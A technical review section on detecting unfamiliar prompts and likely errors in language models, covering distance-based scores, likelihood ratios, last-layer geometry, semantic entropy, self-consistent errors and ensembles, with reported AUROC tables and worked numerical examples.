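Before a language model computes its logits, each layer of the network represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects or in similar styles tend to have similar vectors. Anyone who can run the model can therefore compare a new prompt's vectors with those of familiar prompts, without relying on the model's confidence. Some scores use this comparison, while others use only the geometry of the last layer and need no familiar data.

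### Mahalanobis distance

To set up the comparison, an engineer runs several thousand familiar prompts through the model and averages the final-layer vectors of each prompt's tokens, so that each prompt becomes one point. The points form a cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. For a new prompt with average vector z, the Mahalanobis distance is

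MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly, this is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change how prompts rank. Suppose the familiar points have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A prompt 3 units from the centre in the first direction scores (3/3)² = 1, which is ordinary, but one 3 units away in the second direction scores (3/0.5)² = 36.

Some texts are far from almost everything, perhaps because of odd formatting. Relative Mahalanobis distance allows for this by subtracting the distance to a second cloud, fitted to a broad collection of web text:

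RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

With a detector fitted on news, a badly formatted news article might be 40 from the news cloud and 55 from the web cloud, so it scores 40 − 55 = −15 and passes. A recipe might be 30 from the news cloud and 10 from the web cloud, so it scores 30 − 10 = +20. The detector flags the recipe even though it is closer to the news cloud than the article is.

### Summaries and translations

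In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied both distances to models that summarise and translate. These were encoder-decoder models, which read the input with one network and write the output with another. Chat models use a single network for both, so the results are mainly of historical interest. However, Ren, Luo and colleagues measured unfamiliarity and output quality side by side, which few later studies have done.

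The summariser was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on BBC articles. The researchers computed one distance from the article and another from the model's summary. For the summary distance, they fitted the familiar cloud to the human-written BBC summaries and the background cloud to summaries the model produced for web pages. The table shows the AUROC for separating BBC articles from four other kinds of text.

| Signal | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
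|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Energy score | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.424 for perplexity means the model was usually more confident when summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles than when summarising the BBC articles it had trained on. One reason may be that it tended to write "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles, and a model can assign very high probability to every token in a stock sentence. Another possible reason, noted by Hofmann and colleagues, is that an article has many acceptable summaries, so even a good summary of a familiar article can have a fairly high perplexity.

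In translation from English to French, the relative distance of the source sentence reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets, while perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, the distance scored 0.389. These texts shared the most words with the training data, and the model translated them better than any other set, averaging 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences. Flagging them as a different source would have caused the system to reject its best translations. The distance did flag a set of sentences from online news discussions, with an AUROC of 0.86, although the model translated them about as well as the held-out ones (0.671).

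### Predicting quality as well as origin

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the signals predict summary quality. For each of four datasets, three people rated 100 summaries from 1 to 5. The next table gives Kendall's τ between each signal's confidence and the median rating. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of summaries, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With 100 summaries, values below about 0.13 are hard to distinguish from zero.

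| Signal | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, article | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, summary | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and summary distance combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity was useful for predicting the quality of BBC summaries but much less useful for Reddit stories and dialogues. The article's distance had no clear relation to quality within any single dataset, but it predicted quality better than perplexity when all four were mixed, because it separated the datasets the model handled well from those it handled badly. The average ratings, out of 1, were 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for dialogues. The example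 detector in the section on scoring had an AUROC of 0.62 for errors for the same reason.

Besides separating datasets, the summary's distance predicts quality within the dialogues, where perplexity does not. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from real summaries. If so, this distance partly measures the failure itself, while the article's distance measures only the conditions in which failure is more likely.

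Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and distance by converting each to a percentile rank and adding the ranks. The combination had the highest correlation of the four scores in the mixed set because perplexity is useful on familiar articles and distance on unfamiliar ones. The researchers interpret perplexity as measuring aleatoric uncertainty and distance as measuring epistemic uncertainty. A system that used the combined score to abstain dropped Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept almost all the BBC and CNN articles until it had refused about 30% of all inputs. In translation, the source sentence's distance alone was a worse guide to quality (0.195) than perplexity (0.286), but the two together reached 0.361.

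The same experiments show that a method can be better at detecting out-of-distribution text but worse at predicting summary quality. The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate the representations of BBC articles from those of web pages. It flagged CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for relative distance, but its correlation with quality in the mixed set was lower, at 0.233 compared with 0.336. The classifier gave news articles from other publishers much the same scores as dialogues, although the model summarised the CNN and Daily Mail articles far better. Relative distance placed those articles between BBC articles and dialogues, which distinguishes their origin less clearly but better reflects how well the model summarises them.

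### AP-OOD and the trouble with averages

Averaging a prompt's token vectors can erase what makes it unusual. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two-token texts in two dimensions. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't tell them apart.

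Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It starts from the fact that Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum over directions w₁, w₂ and so on:

MD(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z − wⱼ·μ)²

For each direction w, AP-OOD weights every token in proportion to exp(β w·token), so tokens that point along w count for more. It averages the prompt's tokens with these weights, does the same for all the tokens in the familiar data, and squares the difference between the two averages along w. The score is the sum of these squared differences over many directions. If β is 0, all tokens count equally and the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

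In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2 along w. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is about 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0 along w, so their weighted average is 0. The squared difference from the familiar data is now about 3.7 for an unfamiliar text and 0 for a familiar one.

AP-OOD learns its directions from familiar data while the language model stays fixed. Training reduces the distances of familiar texts, and a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance small. If examples of unfamiliar text are available, training can also increase their distances.

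Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the same kinds of summariser and translator that Ren and colleagues used. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share FPR95 too, but the definition used so far has the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs reversed. The table gives averages over four unfamiliar datasets for summarisation and eight for translation, with no unfamiliar text used in training.

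| Signal | Summarisation, AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs missed | Translation, AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| AP-OOD, input | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |
| AP-OOD, output | 0.96 | 16% | 0.77 | 70% |

AP-OOD detects unfamiliar articles much better in summarisation, especially those from CNN and the Daily Mail, where it missed 13%, compared with 92% for Mahalanobis distance. In translation, the best version still missed 70% of unfamiliar sentences. Possible reasons are that a sentence has fewer tokens than an article and that some of the translation test sets may not differ much from the training data.

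The summarisation result is a smaller improvement if the comparison includes methods that use background text. On the same four datasets, Ren and colleagues' logistic regression on the article's representation also averaged an AUROC of 0.99. But AP-OOD reached this level without background text, which is an advantage for languages or subjects where a broad collection of text is hard to find.

The two studies report conflicting results for perplexity in translation. Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.34 for texts about computing and 0.36 for film subtitles, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.91 for both. Both teams trained a Transformer of the same basic design on the same English–French data, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, with a different optimisation method. Whatever the cause, perplexity needs testing on the exact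 model in use, because it can be strongly backward for one model and good for another.

Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether AP-OOD predicts the quality of a summary or translation. They tried it on Pythia-160M, a small single-network language model, but list large language models as future work. One difficulty they mention is that large models are trained in several phases on very broad data, which makes it unclear what should count as familiar.

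### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Fine-tuning itself can supply the reference. A model fine-tuned on legal documents gives legal text a higher probability than it did before, but it has no particular reason to do so for recipes. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* turns this into a score:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

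A high score marks text as unfamiliar. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, justifies this score. It shows that the best possible score for telling familiar from unfamiliar text is the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two true distributions. Those distributions are unknown, so the two models stand in for them.

The fine-tuned model's probability is not enough on its own, because long texts have lower probabilities than short ones. Suppose a long legal document has a log-probability of −200 under the pretrained model and −150 under the fine-tuned one, while a short recipe has −20 under both. The recipe looks much more familiar if we compare only the fine-tuned probabilities. The log of the ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability is −50 for the legal document and 0 for the recipe, which correctly ranks the legal document as closer to the fine-tuning data.

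This problem is severe in practice. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on newsgroup posts and tested it on short sentences from film reviews, raw probability had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it almost always ranked familiar and unfamiliar texts in the wrong order. The ratio's AUROC was 1.000. Length may still have helped the ratio, because a long familiar text accumulates a larger difference between the two models than a short one. On requests to virtual assistants, which are all short, the ratio reached 0.99 on two datasets and 0.92 on a third.

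The ratio also depends on unfamiliar text being ordinary language, which the pretrained model can predict. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and raw probability did better on these messages (0.960) than the ratio (0.866) when no spam was available for training.

Questions are harder, because a short question contains little text for the comparison. The researchers therefore had the fine-tuned model answer first. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, for example, turned a yes-or-no question about whether the US has nuclear power plants into a calculation and answered 30. The researchers then computed the ratio for the question alone, the answer alone, both together, and the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC for separating each model's own subject from BoolQ, a set of general yes-or-no questions.

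| Fine-tuned model (familiar questions) | Question | Answer by itself | Both together | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 7B (competition mathematics) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| law-chat 7B (case law) | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| medicine-chat 7B (biomedical research) | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Using the answer alone is the safest of the four variants. Over 18 combinations of model, familiar questions and unfamiliar questions, its AUROC never fell below 0.496, while each of the other three fell to about 0.2 or lower at least once. The researchers describe it as consistently the best choice, but on BoolQ that is true only for law. An engineer without labelled unfamiliar questions could not tell that the best variant for mathematics is the worst for law.

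These tests measure where a question comes from, not whether the answer is right, though for a model as specialised as MetaMath the two are probably closely related. The researchers suggest using the score to choose which model should answer, so that general questions go to a general model. This is a sensible use of an OOD detector, since the specialised model only has to be less suitable for the question, not wrong.

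### Scores from the last layer alone

Liu and colleagues adapted two image-classification scores that need no familiar data. Both use the last layer, where each token v in the vocabulary has a weight vector w_v and a constant b_v. The token's logit is w_v·z + b_v, where z is now the representation at a single step rather than an average over a prompt.

NCI, short for Neural Collapse-inspired, measures how closely the representation lines up with the weight vector of the top token, c:

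NCI = w_c·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and μ is the average representation over the training data. A low NCI signals uncertainty. Computing this average is impractical for a large model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. For a model whose constants b_v are all zero, such as Llama-3.2-3B, this point is the origin. NCI is then the maximum logit divided by the length of the representation, so scaling up the representation doesn't raise the score. On commonsense questions, this substitute worked better (an AUROC of 0.661) than an average computed from similar questions (0.628).

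The other score, fDBD (fast decision-boundary-based detector), measures how far the representation would have to move before a different token won. For a rival token r, the distance is

D(r) = |(w_c − w_r)·z + (b_c − b_r)| / ‖w_c − w_r‖

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator measures how different the two weight vectors are. fDBD averages this distance over the k strongest alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖, and a small result indicates uncertainty.

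Suppose z is (4, 1), the constants are zero, and three tokens have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Their logits are 4, 1 and 3.8, so the first token ranks highest. NCI is 4/4.12 = 0.97, close to its maximum of 1 for this token. The distance from z to the second token's boundary is 3/1.41 = 2.12, and the distance to the third's is 0.2/0.63 = 0.32. Dividing by 4.12 gives 0.51 and 0.08. fDBD is their average, 0.30, or 0.08 with k = 1. The third token's nearby boundary lowers fDBD but doesn't affect NCI.

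To score a whole answer, Liu and colleagues average either score over all its tokens. They tested this on CSQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems). The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Signal | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
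| MSP | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD, all rivals | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| fDBD, tuned k | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The gain over the best softmax signal is 0.03 on each dataset. AQuA has only 254 questions, so a gap of that size could be chance, but the pattern also appears in other models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, tuned fDBD scored 0.725, 0.772 and 0.782, while perplexity scored 0.619, 0.715 and 0.717. On the larger Qwen3-32B, fDBD with all rivals scored 0.04 to 0.11 higher than perplexity on all three datasets. Tuning k matters little, since every value tried on CSQA gave between 0.682 and 0.692. fDBD adds negligible time, taking 32.7 milliseconds per token compared with 31.9 for ordinary generation.

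The comparison is not entirely fair to semantic entropy. It uses only three samples, and whole responses are hard to group by meaning because two correct solutions can follow different reasoning. A natural alternative would compare only the final answers. Agreement among five sampled answers was the strongest signal in tests on MATH and BBH by Li, Qiang and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can have less of an advantage on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long, though they give no figures. Averaging over a written solution may combine signs of uncertainty from many steps, but a two-word answer has few steps to average. The scores did better on TruthfulQA, which has longer, open-ended answers. NCI reached 0.682 there and fDBD 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity.

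These experiments show that NCI and fDBD, which come from OOD detection and use geometry designed to spot new classes of image, can also help to spot reasoning errors. The experiments don't test the scores on unfamiliar prompts or new kinds of task. CSQA, GSM8K and AQuA are ordinary public benchmarks, the prompts included worked examples, and the study compares right answers with wrong ones rather than familiar questions with unfamiliar ones.

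### When length does the work

Distances can also reflect a prompt's length. Saghir (2026) tested this in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, using ordinary messages as the reference data. The prompts to flag were spam, hate speech, toxic chat messages or jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training).

To remove the effect of length, Saghir sorted the messages into bins of similar token count and drew equal numbers of ordinary and unusual messages from each bin. The table shows AUROCs before and after this matching. Input-D²H combines the spread of a prompt's token vectors within each layer with their drift between layers. Other researchers designed the original to detect hallucinated answers, and Saghir adapted it to prompts. CED-1C compares a prompt's distance from the familiar data with the distances of similar familiar examples. Input-TV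 measures how much the distance changes from layer to layer. Saghir's own score is the Mahalanobis distance computed on nine features that describe how the representation changes through the network.

| Score | Spam, all | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.626 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
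| Nine-feature distance | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

On the full spam data, Input-D²H looks like the best of the four, but after matching for length it is the worst and barely better than guessing. The spam messages were on average more than twice as long as the ordinary ones, so a score that mostly measured length would have done well on the full data. Matching raised Input-TV's scores, so differences in length can also hide a useful signal.

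Matching left only 30% of the messages in the spam test, 59 of each kind, because few ordinary messages are as long as typical spam. The matched figures therefore describe only messages of the lengths that both kinds share. Input-D²H may still be useful where unfamiliar prompts really are longer, but an engineer could count the tokens there instead.

### Farther away but closer together

Even when prompts are matched for length, a distance can rank them in the wrong order. On held-out hate speech, Saghir's nine-feature distance had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful messages tended to be closer to the familiar centre than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled messages reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain information that helps tell the two apart.

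The cause is that a distance depends on a group's spread as well as its position. For any group of points,

average squared distance from the reference = squared distance of the group's own centre + spread around that centre

Suppose the familiar prompts are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their centre is (0, 0), and their spread is the same in every direction, so Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance. Each familiar prompt has a squared distance of 2 from the centre. Two unfamiliar prompts are at (−0.1, 1.2) and (0.1, 1.2).

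| Group | Centre term | Spread term | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.44 | 0.01 | 1.45 |

The unfamiliar group's centre is farther away, but both of its members are closer than every familiar prompt, so the distance has an AUROC of 0. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly, because 1.2 is higher than any familiar value.

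The pattern is milder in the hate speech data. Compared with ordinary messages, the hateful ones had a centre term 0.38 higher and a spread term 2.08 lower. To check that spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved the hateful messages' points away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. In the spam data, where the unusual group was more spread out, equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. This adjustment is useful only for diagnosis, because it requires knowing which group each message belongs to.

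Rankings were backward again on toxic news comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), two tests for which Saghir fixed the method in advance. They were not clearly backward on any of ten other datasets, where five results were clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Distance from the centre may be a poor test when the reference data are broad. A general assistant's familiar prompts cover many subjects and styles, so they spread widely. Prompts from one new task, such as hundreds of similar Boolean expressions, may form a tight group closer to the overall centre than many familiar prompts are. Fitting separate clouds to different kinds of familiar prompt, or measuring the distance to the nearest familiar examples, might help, but Saghir's results show that the second method doesn't always work.

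For that test, Saghir averaged the final-layer vectors, much as Ren and colleagues did, and measured the distance to the ten nearest familiar examples. The table compares this distance with two softmax signals computed over the prompt's own tokens, with lengths matched.

| Unfamiliar prompts | Nearest-neighbour distance | Energy score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news (reference: world news) | 0.924 | 0.658 | 0.539 |
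| Spam | 0.925 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.336 | 0.607 | 0.591 |

The distance detects changes of topic and spam well. It is strongly backward on toxic messages, meaning that it tends to rate them as less unusual than in-distribution text, and the softmax signals do somewhat better there. The softmax signals are backward on spam, plausibly because spam consists of predictable stock phrases, though Saghir did not test this.

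Anyone who knows that a score is backward can easily reverse it. When Saghir used labelled examples to choose the direction of the nine-feature distance for each task, its average AUROC on held-out messages rose from 0.575 to 0.625. But this requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar prompts, which don't exist for a task that nobody has anticipated.

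## Comparing several answers or several models

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can ask the same question several times, or ask several models, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Unlike distance scores, this doesn't require a collection of familiar data or access to the network's internal representations. Disagreement indicates uncertainty about the answer rather than an unusual prompt. If a model handles a new kind of prompt well, its answers agree and the prompt isn't flagged, so these methods mainly detect errors.

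### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. The system samples several answers to one question, sorts them into groups that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. It can be the share of samples in the group or, if token probabilities are available, the combined probability of the group's answers.

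Suppose a model answers the question "In what year did Concorde last fly?" ten times.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 (correct) | "2003" three times, "In 2003" twice, "It last flew in 2003" once | 0.6 |
| 2000 | "2000" twice, "In 2000" once | 0.3 |
| 2005 | "2005" once | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 with natural logarithms. It can range from 0, when all ten answers agree, to log 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. Without grouping, the six different strings would give an entropy of 1.70, part of which comes from differences in wording.

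The grouping usually relies on a smaller language model that judges entailment, or whether one statement implies another. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. This test can be too strict. "In November 2003" implies "in 2003" but not the reverse, so two correct answers with different amounts of detail can be put in separate groups, which raises the entropy.

A long answer may contain both true and false statements, and a single score can't show which are which. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, checks each sentence separately. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether each one supports the sentence, for example with an entailment model or by asking a language model a yes-or-no question. The method assumes that facts the model learned in training recur across samples more often than details it made up. Suppose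 a biography names a birthplace and a prize. If nine of ten new biographies give the same birthplace but only one mentions the prize, the sentence about the prize is suspect. The method needs no reference text or token probabilities.

### The same false answer every time

That assumption held when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false birthdays in three attempts. It fails when a model has learned a falsehood well enough to repeat it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a repeated error a self-consistent error. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong in the same way.

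They then tested detectors on correct answers mixed with only one kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The researchers had trained the probe, which reads the model's internal representations, on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| Model's own probability that the answer is true | 0.802 | 0.684 |
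| Probe | 0.899 | 0.740 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeat. Much of this drop follows from the definition of a repeated error. An error that appears in every sample has an entropy of 0, and a right answer can't have a lower one, so the AUROC can exceed 0.5 only if the detector uses different samples or weights them by probability. The drop in the other signals is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition.

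Larger models still make errors that repeat across samples. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues counted these errors and the errors that vary from sample to sample. On science questions, the varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore catches a smaller share of larger models' errors.

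*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Participants in a university course had sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On 77% of questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The model got 52% of all the questions wrong, so high agreement was little evidence that an answer was right. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, or 28% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

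Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. In a follow-up, Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. If all fifty samples list the options in the same order, a preference for one letter can therefore be mistaken for confidence. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this preference without requiring more samples.

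The pattern also appears in a newer model. In a small test with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the same questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

Sampling one model repeatedly shows how much its own answers vary. It can't show whether another model, trained equally well, would have answered differently. An ensemble is a set of such models, or of several versions of one model. For M versions with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, the formula for total uncertainty from the first section can be rearranged as

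disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the average entropy of the individual versions. The difference estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models give probabilities for "yes" on a yes-or-no question.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
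| Confident in opposite answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Confident in the same answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same total, so only the split shows that the models disagree in the second. Someone who sampled only Model A would get "yes" about nine times in ten in both the second and third cases. The ensemble can distinguish those two cases, but like sampling a single model, it can't detect a falsehood that both models have learned.

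A deep ensemble obtains the versions by training the same network several times from different random starting points, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off a random selection of its units on each run, so each run acts as a slightly different model. Other methods estimate a probability distribution over the network's parameters and draw versions from it. These methods approximate Bayesian inference, which would weight every possible setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data and prior assumptions.

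A better approximation to Bayesian inference does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2022 result by D'Angelo and Henning that even exact Bayesian inference can be poor at OOD detection with common priors for neural networks. The versions of the model have to agree on the training data, but the prior determines whether they disagree on other inputs.

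### A Bayesian router and four shifted datasets

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis from Imperial College London, applies these methods to only a small part of a language model. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The thesis uses IBM's Granite 3.1 with 3 billion parameters, which has 40 experts per layer. The router computes a logit for each expert, applies the softmax and selects the eight experts with the highest probabilities.

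The best Bayesian version replaces each set of logits with a bell-shaped distribution, which a small added network predicts from the token. The distribution includes correlations between experts, since two experts with similar specialities tend to suit the same tokens. The system draws 35 sets of logits from this distribution, averages the resulting probabilities and picks eight experts. The thesis changes only the layers where a little random noise most often altered the choice of experts.

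The model was first fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that serves as the reference distribution. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing OpenBookQA questions from those in four other multiple-choice sets by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

| Router | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | MedMCQA (medicine) | MMLU law |
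|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.802 |
| Bayesian, independent experts | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.833 |
| Bayesian, correlated experts | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |

The best version improves detection of medical and legal questions by 0.09 and 0.06, but has almost no effect on ARC-Easy. One ARC-Easy question is about why photosynthesis is the foundation of food webs, and it would fit in OpenBookQA. There is little reason to expect a model that has learned to answer elementary science questions to be less certain about this one. Its uncertainty may be appropriate even if it does not show which dataset the question came from. Flagging such questions would also help users little, because the model can probably answer many of them.

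The medical and legal results could partly reflect difficulty. When the ordinary model was trained and tested on the same dataset, it got 75% of OpenBookQA right but only 55% of MedMCQA. Entropy would probably be higher on the medical questions even if they were familiar. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since the model got 88% of ARC-Challenge right after training on it, yet entropy still partly separated that set from OpenBookQA. The shifted tests measure only how well entropy separates questions by source, not whether it was also higher on wrong answers.

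The thesis also tests signals taken from the router itself. The next table compares them.

| Router signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of expert choice, ordinary router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Entropy of expert choice, correlated experts | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 |
| Variance of the logits, correlated experts | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
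| Learned temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 |

The variance of the logits, which measures how widely the 35 draws spread, is a much better signal than the entropy of the expert choice on every set except ARC-Easy. But it is slightly worse than the same model's next-token entropy on all four sets, so it offers no advantage even to an engineer who has already installed this router. Another design uses a small network to set a temperature, which controls how random the choice of experts is. This learned temperature performs no better than guessing, apparently because the network learned to set it low for every input.

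On familiar questions from OpenBookQA, the Bayesian router cut the expected calibration error from 0.252 to 0.015, with accuracy almost unchanged at 74%. OOD detection on ARC-Easy barely changed, so a large improvement in calibration does not guarantee better OOD detection.

*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) extended the calibration tests to Qwen and DeepSeek models and found improvements there too. For Granite, the best router signals still reached only 0.621 on ARC-Easy and 0.709 on ARC-Challenge. The entropy of the expert choice in the temperature design scored 0.834 on MedMCQA, up from 0.683 in the thesis, so that signal may depend heavily on how training goes. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a similarly named method that estimates uncertainty inside the experts instead of the router. Its main reported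 gains are in calibration.

### Ensembles and unanswerable questions

An earlier study, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski, 2024), tested four-member ensembles built from Mistral-7B on both hallucinations and out-of-distribution questions. One ensemble used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them, so each member needs only its own small matrices. The paper's own method adapts an earlier technique, BatchEnsemble, to fine-tuning a pretrained model. BatchEnsemble gives all members one shared weight matrix and multiplies it, element by element, by a simple matrix unique to each member.

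The researchers computed the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of each answer and trained ordinary classifiers to predict hallucinations from them. They used three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** The model had to answer from a passage or say "I don't know" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Any other reply to an unanswerable question counted as a hallucination. A third of the fine-tuning questions were unanswerable.
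- **Factual:** The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and every wrong answer counted as a hallucination.
- **Out of distribution:** The researchers fine-tuned the models only on answerable questions about passages, then tested them on unanswerable ones.

The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for each method.

| Source of uncertainty | Faithfulness | Factual | Out of distribution |
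|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| Four samples from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% | 62.2% |

These are accuracies, not AUROCs, so they depend on how many answers were wrong. The LoRA ensemble got only 44.6% of MMLU questions right, so calling every answer a hallucination would have been about 55% accurate. The ensemble was best at detecting factual errors, but it also made more of them than a single fine-tuned model, which got 56.3% of the questions right.

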